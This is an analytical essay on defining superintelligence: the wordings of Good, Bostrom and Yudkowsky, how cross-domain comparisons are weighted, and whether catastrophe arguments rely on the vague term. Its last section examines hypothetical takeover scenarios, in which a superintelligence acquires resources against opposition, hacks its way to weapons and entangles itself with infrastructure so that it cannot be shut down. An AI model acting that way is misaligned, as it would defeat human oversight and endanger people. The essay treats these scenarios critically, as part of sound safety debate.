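# Superintelligence as a Definition: Is "Smarter Than a Human" a Useful Threshold, and Can Anything Beyond It Be Specified?

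## Where the definition came from and what it is used for

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term. Bostrom meant it to cover any kind of mind, including an enhanced human brain. Most people who use the word now mean a machine, and many write ASI, for artificial superintelligence, to make that clear.

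The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do". The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, places this remark near the start of the tradition. Turing offered no definition, and the first influential one came in 1965.

### The main wordings

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. He used the definition in an argument that depends on the word "all", because designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any engineer, so it could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good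 called this runaway result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

I. J. Good had little interest in a machine that only matched a person. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but argued that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

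The best-known early definition of "superintelligence" is in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Good had defined a machine, whereas Bostrom allowed an intellect of any construction, such as a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue. Bostrom also replaced Good's "all" with "practically every", so a few exceptions no longer disqualify a candidate. Good's intelligence explosion followed from his definition, or very nearly. Under Bostrom's wording, machine design could be one of the exceptions, so anyone arguing for the explosion has to add the assumption that it isn't.

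The 2014 book defines superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The definition now refers to performance instead of smartness and to "humans" without saying which ones, and the words "of interest" let a reader ignore domains that nobody cares about. A chapter later, Bostrom writes of intellects able to "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in "many very general cognitive domains", which restores the comparison with the best minds but reduces the breadth. Later still, he reserves "strong superintelligence" for a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. On Edge, an online magazine of ideas, the breadth is "every significant" cognitive domain. Bostrom does not seem to have considered any of this a change of mind. In a note to the book, he says his definition resembles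 his own earlier ones and is very similar to Good's.

Taken literally, all these wordings fail for easy tasks. Nothing can greatly exceed a competent adult at noughts and crosses, because even perfect play only draws. In *Superintelligent*, an entry on a forum for AI safety researchers, Yudkowsky (2016) addresses this by rating performance within a single domain on a five-level scale: subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all people most of the time, and than most people all of the time), strongly superhuman (better than everyone by a significant margin) and optimal (impossible to improve on). A superintelligence is then a system that is either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain.

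| Wording | Compared with | Margin | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | any man, however clever | far surpasses | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | much smarter | practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014, first version | humans | greatly exceeds | virtually all domains of interest |
| Bostrom, 2014, second version | the best current human minds | greatly outperforms | many very general cognitive domains |
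| Yudkowsky, 2016 | all humans | significant margin, or optimal | all cognitive domains |

### Narrow skill and general ability

The breadth requirement excludes animals and machines that outperform people in only one domain. Bats read sonar better than people do, calculators beat everyone at arithmetic, and chess programs beat everyone at chess. As Wilks points out, a definition without "many domains" would have included machines that have existed for decades. Bostrom's example is Deep Fritz, a chess program he does not count as a superintelligence because it is smart only at chess. When he means a system with one specialty, he adds it to the name, so an "engineering superintelligence" would vastly outperform the best human minds at engineering and perhaps at nothing else.

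It was not always obvious that a machine could be very good at one task without having general ability. Good wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring the world "within an ace" of ultraintelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. It is broader than a chess program, but it doesn't have to exceed human ability by the margin that superintelligence requires. Definitions of AGI usually take an ordinary person as the standard. In expert surveys in 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked about a similar concept, "human-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can practise most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The computer scientist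 Nils Nilsson, when asked for his own estimated dates, preferred a threshold of about 80% of jobs.

AGI and superintelligence may be closer together than they look. Software is easy to copy and, with the right hardware, easy to speed up. If a machine could do everything a person can, running it ten thousand times faster would make it one of the kinds of superintelligence Bostrom describes.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

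Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can, only much faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular person's brain. An emulation running at ten thousand times the biological rate would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

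A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius on the level of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom has to explain this by analogy, since nobody has met a mind smarter than the smartest humans. Elephants and chimpanzees lack some human abilities, above all complex language, and neither more time nor greater numbers would supply them. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people in intelligence as people are above these animals.

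*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the book, illustrates the distinction with baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. The guide also gives an example of how the first two differ. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. It is not obvious what multiplying quality by ten would mean.

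One objection to MegaEarth, raised in the discussion under the guide, is that Europe in 1700 had fewer than 200 million people and still had Newton, while today's far larger population of scientists has not produced proportionally more Newtons. One reader blamed organisation, arguing that a field can absorb only so many discoveries however many people work in it. Others answered that earlier scientists had already solved the easy problems. The evidence offered there does not settle which explanation is right, but either would mean that 700,000 geniuses would achieve much less than the number suggests.

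Wilks objects to the speed form of superintelligence because fast calculators have been around for decades and no one thinks them intelligent. He is right that speed alone is not enough, but the definition already requires the system to do everything a human intellect can do. His stronger objection is to Bostrom's claim that any one of the three forms could in time build the other two. Wilks sees no reason why faster thinking should lead to better thinking. By his account, the gains in AI came from better theories and algorithms and from greater capacity, not from processor speed as such. Bostrom could reply that a sped-up mind would itself devise better theories. No definition can settle whether centuries of ordinary research, packed into days, would produce a mind of higher quality.

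The collective form also departs from Bostrom's earlier position. In the 1990s he wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and they do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, you cannot have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he was willing to treat firms, countries and even humankind as loosely defined systems that solve intellectual problems. None of them qualifies yet, but only because he sets the threshold at the performance of the early twenty-first century. He says that present-day humanity could count as approaching superintelligence if the threshold were set at the performance of the Pleistocene. MegaEarth meets the later definition but apparently fails the earlier one, since nobody could hold a real-time conversation with it either.

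### Why Bostrom left it loose

Bostrom called his 2014 definition tentative and a "rough characterization", and a chapter later he conceded that it was "still quite vague". He saw no urgent need to make it more precise. He was interested in what might lead to superintelligence and what would follow, and for that purpose he left open how the system works inside and whether it has conscious experience. The definition also had to cover several possible routes to superintelligence, including AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement and better-organised groups of people, so it could not be specific to any one of them.

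Bostrom also didn't want trivial abilities to decide what counts as superintelligence. If a very fast system could do everything a person can except dance a mazurka, he would still count it as a speed superintelligence, because he cares about abilities with economic or strategic importance. So he declined to "expunge every remnant of vagueness" and trusted readers to interpret the wording sensibly.

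"Vague" has a narrower meaning in philosophy than in ordinary talk. A word is vague in this sense if it has borderline cases that no further fact would settle. This differs from ambiguity, which is having separate senses. "A light suitcase" is ambiguous because it can mean a pale suitcase or one that is easy to lift, and a listener who is unsure can ask which is meant. But "light" is still vague when it means easy to lift. A suitcase of two kilos is light and one of forty is not, but people will hesitate over one of eleven even though they know its weight. Airlines have to decide which bags to charge for, so they set a limit in kilos instead of relying on the word.

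"Superintelligence" is ambiguous because it can refer to a speed, collective or quality form, and because it can mean outdoing people in general, the best of them, or all of them together. It is also vague, because "greatly" and "virtually all" have no sharp boundaries. Resolving the ambiguity doesn't remove the vagueness. Someone who specifies the speed form still has to say how much faster, and Bostrom's gloss on "much", something like "multiple orders of magnitude", also has borderline cases.

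### What people use it for

People now use this definition in at least three ways. One is as a milestone in forecasting. Bostrom and Müller asked their respondents how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Respondents as a whole gave a 10% chance that it would happen within two years and a 75% chance that it would happen within thirty. The most-cited AI researchers among them gave 5% and 50%.

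The definition is also a premise in arguments about catastrophe. Bostrom argues that if a machine far better than people at strategy, persuasion and engineering had different goals from theirs, people might permanently lose control of the future. More recently, people have proposed rules under which reaching superintelligence, or trying to, would trigger a prohibition. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a public petition, calls for such a prohibition.

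These uses need different degrees of precision. Someone arguing about catastrophe can choose a case far above any plausible threshold and ignore the borderline ones. A forecaster needs people to agree, at least roughly, on whether superintelligence has arrived. A regulator needs a threshold precise enough to decide borderline cases.

The first question is whether "smarter than a human" is a useful threshold. Early on, some AI researchers thought the notion of a "human level" was ill-defined or misleading, according to interviews that Bostrom cites.

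The second question is whether anyone can describe intelligence above the human level, beyond saying that it is greater. Bostrom concedes that he cannot list the problems that only a superintelligence could solve. He expects their parts to depend on each other so closely that nobody could solve or check them piece by piece, and he accepts that we may be unable even to identify some of them. He does offer concrete examples, such as protein folding and self-replicating space probes, but Wilks doubts that Bostrom or his readers know enough to tell whether these require a superintelligence. His doubt about protein folding proved justified in 2020, when AlphaFold, a program from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, learned to predict the folded shapes of most proteins despite being as narrow as Deep Fritz. In 2026, Google DeepMind proposed its own definition of a level above the human one.

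## What "smarter than a human" leaves open

Others can check a claim that a machine is smarter than a human only if they know which people it beats, at which tasks, by how much, and under what conditions. They also need to know how to combine the results if the machine wins at some tasks and loses at others. In *From AGI to ASI*, the report that contains Google DeepMind's definition, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask "on what tasks?" and "compared to which humans?" but leave the detailed answers aside. They focus on systems far above the human level, where the details may not matter, but those details can determine whether a system closer to that level counts as smarter than a human.

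### Five choices that change the verdict

In February 1996 an early version of Deep Blue lost a six-game chess match to Garry Kasparov by four points to two. It would have beaten almost anyone else alive. So it was "better than a human" at chess if the comparison was with the median adult, but not if it was with the best player.

This choice matters for broad systems too. Genewein and colleagues consider a system that performs at the level of a human expert, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks. Experts could match it in their own fields, but nobody is an expert in everything, so it would have a wider range of expertise than any single person. They accept that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence. Their own definition sets a much higher standard, the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could achieve.

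"Smarter than a human" also leaves the margin open. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch against Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½. That is enough for "exceeds", but Bostrom's wording requires "greatly exceeds", and few people would say that of this result. Margins are also measured in different units, such as rating points, seconds or the percentage of questions answered correctly, and a big lead in one has no obvious equivalent in another.

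The choice of tasks is more contentious. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar would ask whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that it should go into an average American home and make coffee. A language model without a robot body would fail Wozniak's test no matter how much money it made. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects these and other definitions, some of which leave out physical tasks.

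Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that there is no neutral list of tasks, because "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Whoever picks the tasks also decides which abilities are worth having. A related result in the formal theory of intelligence is a proof that general ability is always relative to some distribution of tasks.

The conditions of a comparison include time, tools, cost and the number of copies or attempts. The clearest example of the effect of time is *RE-Bench*, a set of seven open-ended machine learning engineering problems from the evaluation organisation METR. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. When experts and AI agents each had two hours in total per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with even more time they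 scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could divide their time among several attempts and keep the best one, so the result also depended on the number of attempts.

Newer models do far better on these problems. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 0.97, compared with 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.5. But these are pass-or-fail figures, and the page gives no results for humans, so they don't show whether humans or models would be ahead after a given number of hours.

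Whether a machine counts as smarter than a human also depends on cost and on which tools the human may use. A pocket calculator beats anyone at arithmetic unless that person may use one too. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the price of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If people could do the same job for $1 million, the machine would lose a comparison at equal cost today and win it within a decade without becoming any more capable.

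The last choice is how to combine results. The decathlon, for example, uses a table to convert performances in ten events into points. Under the table in use in 1984, Jürgen Hingsen and Daley Thompson had equal best totals of 8,798 points. A new table then rescored the same performances and put Thompson ahead, by 8,847 to 8,832.

### A worked example of weighting

Suppose two systems take three tests, each marked out of 100.

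| | Mathematics | Negotiation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| System B | 60 | 70 | 80 |

The usual way to get one number from several tests is to take a weighted average of the scores.

| Weight on mathematics, negotiation, planning | A's total | B's total | "Smarter" system |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third each | 66.7 | 70 | B |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 76 | 66 | A |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 60 | 74 | B |

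Suppose mathematics gets a weight of *w* and the other two tests split the rest evenly. A leads by 30 points in mathematics and trails by an average of 20 on the other two, so its overall lead is 30*w* − 20(1 − *w*), or 50*w* − 20. This is positive when *w* is above 0.4. Someone who gives mathematics 35% of the weight and someone who gives it 45% will disagree about which system is smarter even if they accept the same scores, so testing the systems again won't settle the disagreement.

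Psychologists have a way to reduce this problem when measuring people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a statistical factor called *g* represents what the results have in common. If *g* measured a real general ability, that would be a reason to prefer some weights to others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues review the objections. One is that the method behind *g* can show that a common cause would explain the correlations, but can't rule out other explanations. Another is that psychologists end up validating intelligence tests against other intelligence tests.

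Even a perfectly sound *g* would describe a pattern in human scores that machines need not share. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note in passing in *Multidimensional Adjectives* that a person with extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning is quite unlikely, so it might not trouble us if the meaning of "intelligent" left such a case undecided. Among machines, such uneven abilities are ordinary. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot hold a conversation. Genewein and colleagues point out that any real system's abilities may be jagged compared with a human's. The word "intelligent" works tolerably well for people partly because people are so alike, and that similarity is missing when we compare a person with a machine.

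### How dominance avoids the weights

If we add System C, which scores 95 in mathematics, 75 in negotiation and 85 in planning, it dominates A and B, meaning that it is better on every dimension compared. No choice of weights can put A or B ahead overall, because C's overall lead is the sum of its leads on the separate tests, each multiplied by a weight that is never negative.

Weak Pareto, named after a similar rule in economics, is the principle that a candidate ahead on every dimension is ahead overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider it almost incontestable. It doesn't require a common unit, because a judge only has to know who is ahead on each dimension. One dimension can be measured in rating points and another judged by a panel.

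Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" comes close to requiring dominance. It allows a few exceptions, so weights still matter a little, but the word "greatly" limits how much. Suppose a system leads people by 30 points in every domain except a handful, where it trails by 30. People come out ahead overall only if that handful gets more than half of the total weight. If the system trails by only 10, the handful needs more than three quarters. In general, if the system leads by *d* in most domains and trails by *e* in the exceptions, the exceptions must carry more than *d*/(*d* + *e*) of the weight to put people ahead. That share grows with the lead, so overturning a larger lead takes a more eccentric weighting.

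The same reasoning covers much of what the phrase "smarter than a human" leaves open. A system that outdoes the best experts by a wide margin also outdoes the median adult. If it wins with a time limit of two hours or eight, and on any reasonable budget, nobody has to agree on the time limit or the budget. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call a comparison "determinately true" if it holds on every admissible way of combining the dimensions. Bostrom's definition is therefore much less careless than it looks. He describes a system so far ahead that any sensible way of filling in the missing details gives the same answer, so leaving them open isn't a flaw in the definition.

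It also handles mixed cases well. Dominance by itself doesn't rank A and B, since each beats the other somewhere. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that a rule which counted only dominance would produce "rampant incompleteness", leaving very many pairs unranked. That would be a serious fault in an account of everyday comparisons such as "healthier than", but it is tolerable for a milestone, because a system with a mixed record hasn't reached the milestone.

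The definition's weak point is the word "virtually", which limits neither how badly a superintelligence may do in the exceptional domains nor how much someone may care about them. A system that leads by 10 points nearly everywhere and trails by 90 in the exceptions loses overall if the exceptions have more than a tenth of the total weight. This calculation also requires a common unit across domains, which isn't needed when a system leads in every domain. Yudkowsky's stricter version, which allows no exceptions, avoids both difficulties but is harder to satisfy.

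### Counting the domains

"Virtually all" is a proportion, so it depends on what counts as one domain, and it can change while a system's abilities stay the same. Suppose a system beats people in six domains out of ten, or 60%, and mathematics is one of the six. If someone divides mathematics into twenty branches and the system wins each of them, it has won 25 domains out of 29, or 86%. If someone instead divides one of the four lost domains into twenty, and people win every part, the system has won 6 out of 29, or 21%.

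Bostrom's qualification "of interest" rules out trivial domains, such as dancing the mazurka, but leaves open how finely to divide the rest. Lists of university departments, job titles and exam subjects would each give a different percentage of domains in which a system outperforms humans.

Dominance depends less than a percentage does on how tasks are divided, but finer division can still break it. A result in "mathematics" is usually an average over many kinds of problem, so a system can beat people on the average and lose to them in geometry. Once geometry is a separate item on the list, the system no longer dominates. A sceptic can keep dividing until some task turns up that a person does better, such as recognising a particular cousin's handwriting, and the dispute is then about whether that task is of interest.

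The linguist Galit Sassoon has proposed that calling one candidate at least as intelligent as another means that it meets the required standard on at least as many dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that, under this rule, two candidates would be equally intelligent if they met the standard on exactly the same dimensions, even if one scored higher on all of them. Counting the dimensions on which one candidate beats the other has a similar defect, because a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one. Bostrom's "greatly" partly fixes this by requiring a large lead before a domain counts.

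Requiring wins in a high proportion of domains does have a clear advantage over requiring a bare majority. If a majority were enough, three systems could form a circle in which the first beats the second in two domains out of three, the second beats the third in two, and the third beats the first in two. Each would then be smarter than one of the others, and none would be the smartest. Requiring wins in more than two thirds of domains prevents this. Each of the three comparisons would fail in fewer than a third of the domains, so all three would have to hold in at least one domain, which is impossible because three systems can't form a circle within a single domain.

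### The human level moves

People get better at things as their tools improve. An engineer with a computer can do calculations that once needed a room full of clerks, and one with an AI system can do even more. The standard for "better than a human" therefore rises with technology, including the AI it is supposed to measure.

In the extreme case that Genewein and colleagues describe, people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. If that counts as human performance, no machine could be better than people, however capable it was.

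It is already unclear whether some work should count as a machine's performance or a human's. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's recent achievements the conversion of Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The engineer Jarred Sumner supervised the AI that did it. The conversion could count as the work of a machine far faster than any human team, or as the work of an engineer with a new tool, in which case the human level for this kind of work has risen.

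They solve this by fixing the technology that the humans can use. As a minimum, they would expect a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The early date matters because experts with 2010 technology could not take the shortcut of building a superintelligence first. Bostrom had done something similar, but less exact, when he set his threshold for collective superintelligence at the performance of the early twenty-first century.

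Fixing the date keeps the human baseline from moving but makes the comparison harder to carry out. Nobody can recruit twenty thousand experts who know nothing from after 2010 and observe them for a decade. A judge would have to estimate how they would have done, and that estimate would be close to guesswork for problems that hardly existed in 2010. The year is also somewhat arbitrary, since 2005 or 2012 would work about as well.

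Genewein and colleagues keep the 2010 version, but they also consider a test that lets people use any tools they like. A system would count as superintelligent if it did virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of humans. This test needs no cutoff date for the tools and is easier to picture as an experiment. But it sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher, because a machine could be well beyond every unaided expert and still benefit from human help. They also worry that their name for it, "human obsolescence", could mislead people, since humans would still be needed to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile.

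### Borderline cases and real incomparability

Some of these difficulties are more serious than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry distinguishes relative borderline cases from absolute ones. A better method can settle a relative borderline case. For example, you may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but you can find out by calculating his body mass index. No method can settle an absolute borderline case, which is the kind that makes a word vague.

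Evidence can settle some unclear claims about machines, but not those that are unclear because a word is vague. Before METR ran its comparison, it was unclear whether AI agents could outscore experts in two hours, and the experiment settled it. Whether Deep Blue's one-point win was a "great" margin is still unclear, even though everybody knows the score. Specifying the comparison group doesn't remove this vagueness. The encyclopedia's example, "tall for an eighteenth-century French man", specifies the group precisely but still has borderline cases.

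This sort of vagueness is mostly harmless. "Superintelligence" can be a useful word if some possible systems clearly qualify and today's calculators clearly don't. Only the systems in between are unclear, and anyone who needs to classify them can set a cutoff, as airlines do for suitcases.

A deeper problem is whether there is any fact about how systems A and B rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry sets out a test that philosophers use for this, which Ruth Chang calls the small-improvement argument. Suppose neither A nor B seems smarter. If they are equal, raising A's mathematics score from 90 to 91 should make it smarter than B. But most people who couldn't choose between them before still couldn't. So A and B were apparently not equal either.

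One explanation is that "smarter" is vague even as a comparative. Then either A or B is smarter, but it is indeterminate which, because nothing fixes the weights exactly. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are sympathetic to this view, though their theory does not depend on it. Another explanation is that A and B are incomparable, so neither is smarter and they aren't equally smart. Chang thinks there is a fourth relation, being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. But we can still compare them, since Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor.

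If "smarter" is only vague, a committee that picks a set of weights makes an existing order more precise. If two systems are incomparable, the committee creates an order where there was none, and a different committee could create the opposite one without making a mistake. For systems with uneven profiles, that possibility is a reason to distrust any single number for overall intelligence.

A mathematical result seems to make it even harder to combine different abilities into one ranking. Different abilities may need different types of scale. Running time has a true zero, so one program can be twice as fast as another. Chess ratings have no meaningful zero, but the gap between two players' ratings is meaningful. A panel judging poems may produce only an order. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, examine a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about combining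 such scales. Her conditions look reasonable. They include a rule that tiny changes in the scores should not overturn a clear ranking, a rule that the ranking should not depend on arbitrary choices such as the unit, and Weak Pareto. She proved that when the groups of dimensions are not comparable with one another, any method that satisfies these conditions bases the ranking on one group alone. For instance, the ranking of who is smarter might depend only on chess ratings and not at all on the poems.

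Hedden and Nebel resist the natural conclusion that there is no overall intelligence, only particular abilities. That conclusion would also apply to democracy, welfare and biodiversity. They think the theorem relies on too strict a view of what one may do with scores on a given type of scale, and they would give up the condition that expresses this view. Doing so removes an argument that overall comparisons are impossible but doesn't supply a method for making them, and they doubt that a single method would suit every concept.

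System C is smarter than A and B whether "smarter than" is vague or incomplete, and whatever scales the tests use. Incomparability arises among systems that are far ahead of people at some things and far behind at others.

### Is the term empty?

Some critics say that "superintelligence" is meaningless until someone defines intelligence. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects more narrowly to "human-level AI". He asks "which humans, and at which capabilities", and what to do about the abilities in which machines are already superhuman. He prefers to describe AGI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. Separating these properties is helpful because a system can be very capable and still need constant supervision. But he wants all three at levels "matching or exceeding top human capability", so each still depends on a comparison with people.

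In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor criticises AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's definition of superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". She calls this "pretty vague" and asks whether everything a human being does is a task. Playing with your child is intelligent behaviour, she argues, but you are doing it wrong if you treat it as a search for the most efficient solution. When she raised this with Bengio at a conference in 2023, he asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. She thought this missed the point, because human intelligence could be computation and still include much more than completing tasks.

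Vallor also objects to the word "superhuman", which she takes to mean "human, but more so". We don't call a cheetah superhuman just because it runs faster than we do. Superman counts as superhuman because he also loves, grieves and doubts, and Vallor says that today's AI systems do none of these things.

Her question about tasks is a good one, and it is a bigger problem for Bengio's wording than for Bostrom's. A system that beats people at a "vast array" of tasks could lose to them at just as many. Bengio's wording doesn't require it to win at nearly every task, so the choice of weights still matters. But *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* pairs "superhuman" with a second term, "superdangerous", and names the skills that would make a superhuman system dangerous, such as strategic reasoning, persuasion, hacking and inventing new technology. This list provides much of the guidance about which tasks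 matter that "a vast array" lacks, and Bengio adds that an AI need not surpass people on every task to be a threat.

Vallor's objection about the missing human qualities doesn't refute either definition, since both concern performance and Bostrom deliberately left consciousness open. She agrees with Bengio that powerful and unreliable AI systems are dangerous and need urgent regulation, but she objects to the label because she believes it leads people to think less of themselves. One could accept her objection, rename the concept, and still want to know when machines will outperform people at nearly everything.

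The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone. On the website for its 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it also responds to the objection that "intelligence" is an empty concept. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* points out that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the past thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. It argues that something about human brains explains this difference, whether or not anyone can define it. Similarly, people used fire long before they understood combustion, and a forest fire burns people who know no chemistry. MIRI therefore uses "intelligence" as a label for an observed phenomenon, and applies it according to what a system can do rather than how it does it.

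A related objection is that the idea of superintelligence treats intelligence as a single quantity that can keep increasing. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, MIRI agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that more of it may not always bring more power. But animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people and chimpanzees are still clearly far apart. MIRI sees no reason why a similar gap could not open between machines and people.

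The chimpanzee comparison is effective because it is so close to dominance, with humans better at nearly every mental task. There are exceptions. In an experiment that Kyoto University researchers published in 2007, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu beat university students at remembering where numerals had flashed up on a screen. Hardly anyone took this as a reason to doubt that humans are smarter overall. The gap is so wide that we can call humans smarter despite a few exceptions and without an agreed definition of the word.

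So the two essays refute the claim that "superintelligence" means nothing, but they are less help in deciding whether a particular machine has crossed the threshold. A ranger who enforces a ban on fires has to know whether a smouldering log counts, even though nobody needs a definition to run from a forest fire. The example of the chimpanzees also cannot settle whether arguments about catastrophe use the word in one sense throughout.

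## Whether arguments about catastrophe depend on the vague term

Arguments about catastrophe can ignore borderline cases, but they still have to use "superintelligence" in one sense throughout, and the usual argument may not. Its conclusion is about a machine that could defeat everyone who tried to stop it, but a machine could be much smarter than a human without being able to do that.

The argument that a superintelligence with goals contrary to human welfare would eliminate humanity is common in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains of claims, found it in 14 chains from 12 speakers.

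### The argument in five steps

Bostrom spreads his case over several chapters. The part that leads from the existence of a superintelligence to its power over people goes roughly like this:

1. People build a superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.
2. Strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons research are domains of interest, so the machine greatly exceeds human performance in them.
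3. A machine with these skills can acquire money, computers, allies and weapons even if people try to prevent it.
4. With enough of these resources, it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined.
5. It could therefore overpower humanity.

A catastrophe also requires the machine to have goals that lead it to use this power against people.

The abilities in step 2 come from the definition. Nobody has to show that the machine can hack or persuade, because a machine that couldn't would not count as a superintelligence. This reasoning is almost legitimate, though hacking could be one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows. Still, a machine that lacked several strategically important abilities would be a poor example of what Bostrom means.

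Step 3 is less secure because it is about a contest with governments, companies and armies, while the definition compares the machine with "humans". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, infers the machines' victory directly from their intelligence: "given their superior intelligence, they will have the power to do so".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the objection that people could still intervene after building a superintelligence, because it would depend on them for resources and they could keep it away from weapons or shut it down. The paper argues that this underestimates a superintelligence, which could manipulate economic systems, hack its way to weapons, and become so entangled with power grids and financial networks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. These mechanisms are real, but each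 assumes that the machine is better at attacking than people are at defending. Becoming entangled with a power grid would also take time and probably require someone's permission.

Many proponents don't think they need to specify the mechanism of catastrophe. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they consider it impossible to predict precisely what an escaped superintelligence would do, yet tend to expect an outcome incompatible with human life. These positions are consistent, since you can predict that a modern army will defeat a village militia without knowing the army's plan. But that prediction depends on knowing roughly how strong both sides are, and "greatly exceeds human performance" doesn't specify how strong the defenders are.

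### What follows under three readings

If the definition means only that the machine is better than any individual, the machine is the best hacker and strategist in the world, but it may still lose to an intelligence agency with thousands of staff. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk in which the economist Glen Weyl said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because he thinks of it as a collective system instead of a single machine. If he is right, surpassing every individual isn't enough for catastrophe. The comparison is imperfect, though, since a collective made of people can't easily dispense with people.

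If the machine is better than large organisations, it can probably outwit any one company or government agency. That supports step 3 in many situations, but it doesn't show that the machine could defeat several opponents at once. Napoleonic France was stronger than any of its continental neighbours and still lost to a coalition of them.

The case that a machine could overpower humanity is strongest if the machine is better than all of humanity acting together. But this definition covers only cognitive performance, and carrying out a plan also takes materials. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, makes this point in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). If a brilliant plan required transmitters every thousand feet around the world, people could still interfere while someone was building them.

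| Step | Better than any individual | Better than large organisations | Better than humanity acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build it | easiest to support | harder | hardest |
| It excels at strategy, hacking and so on | against one person | against one organisation | against everyone |
| It gains resources despite opposition | unproved | plausible against a single opponent | plausible, given time and access |
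| It becomes more powerful than everyone else | unproved | unproved against a coalition | still depends on physical means |

A stronger reading of the term makes the later steps of the argument easier to defend and the first one harder. If superintelligence were defined as a machine able to overpower humanity, the conclusion would be true by definition, but the whole dispute would then be about whether anyone will build such a machine. It is a mistake to use the weak reading to argue that superintelligence is coming and the strong one to argue that nobody could resist it. One chain of argument in *Why They Disagree*, used by four speakers, comes close to this. It begins with AI that passes human-level intelligence and then describes what a "vastly more intelligent entity" could do to people.

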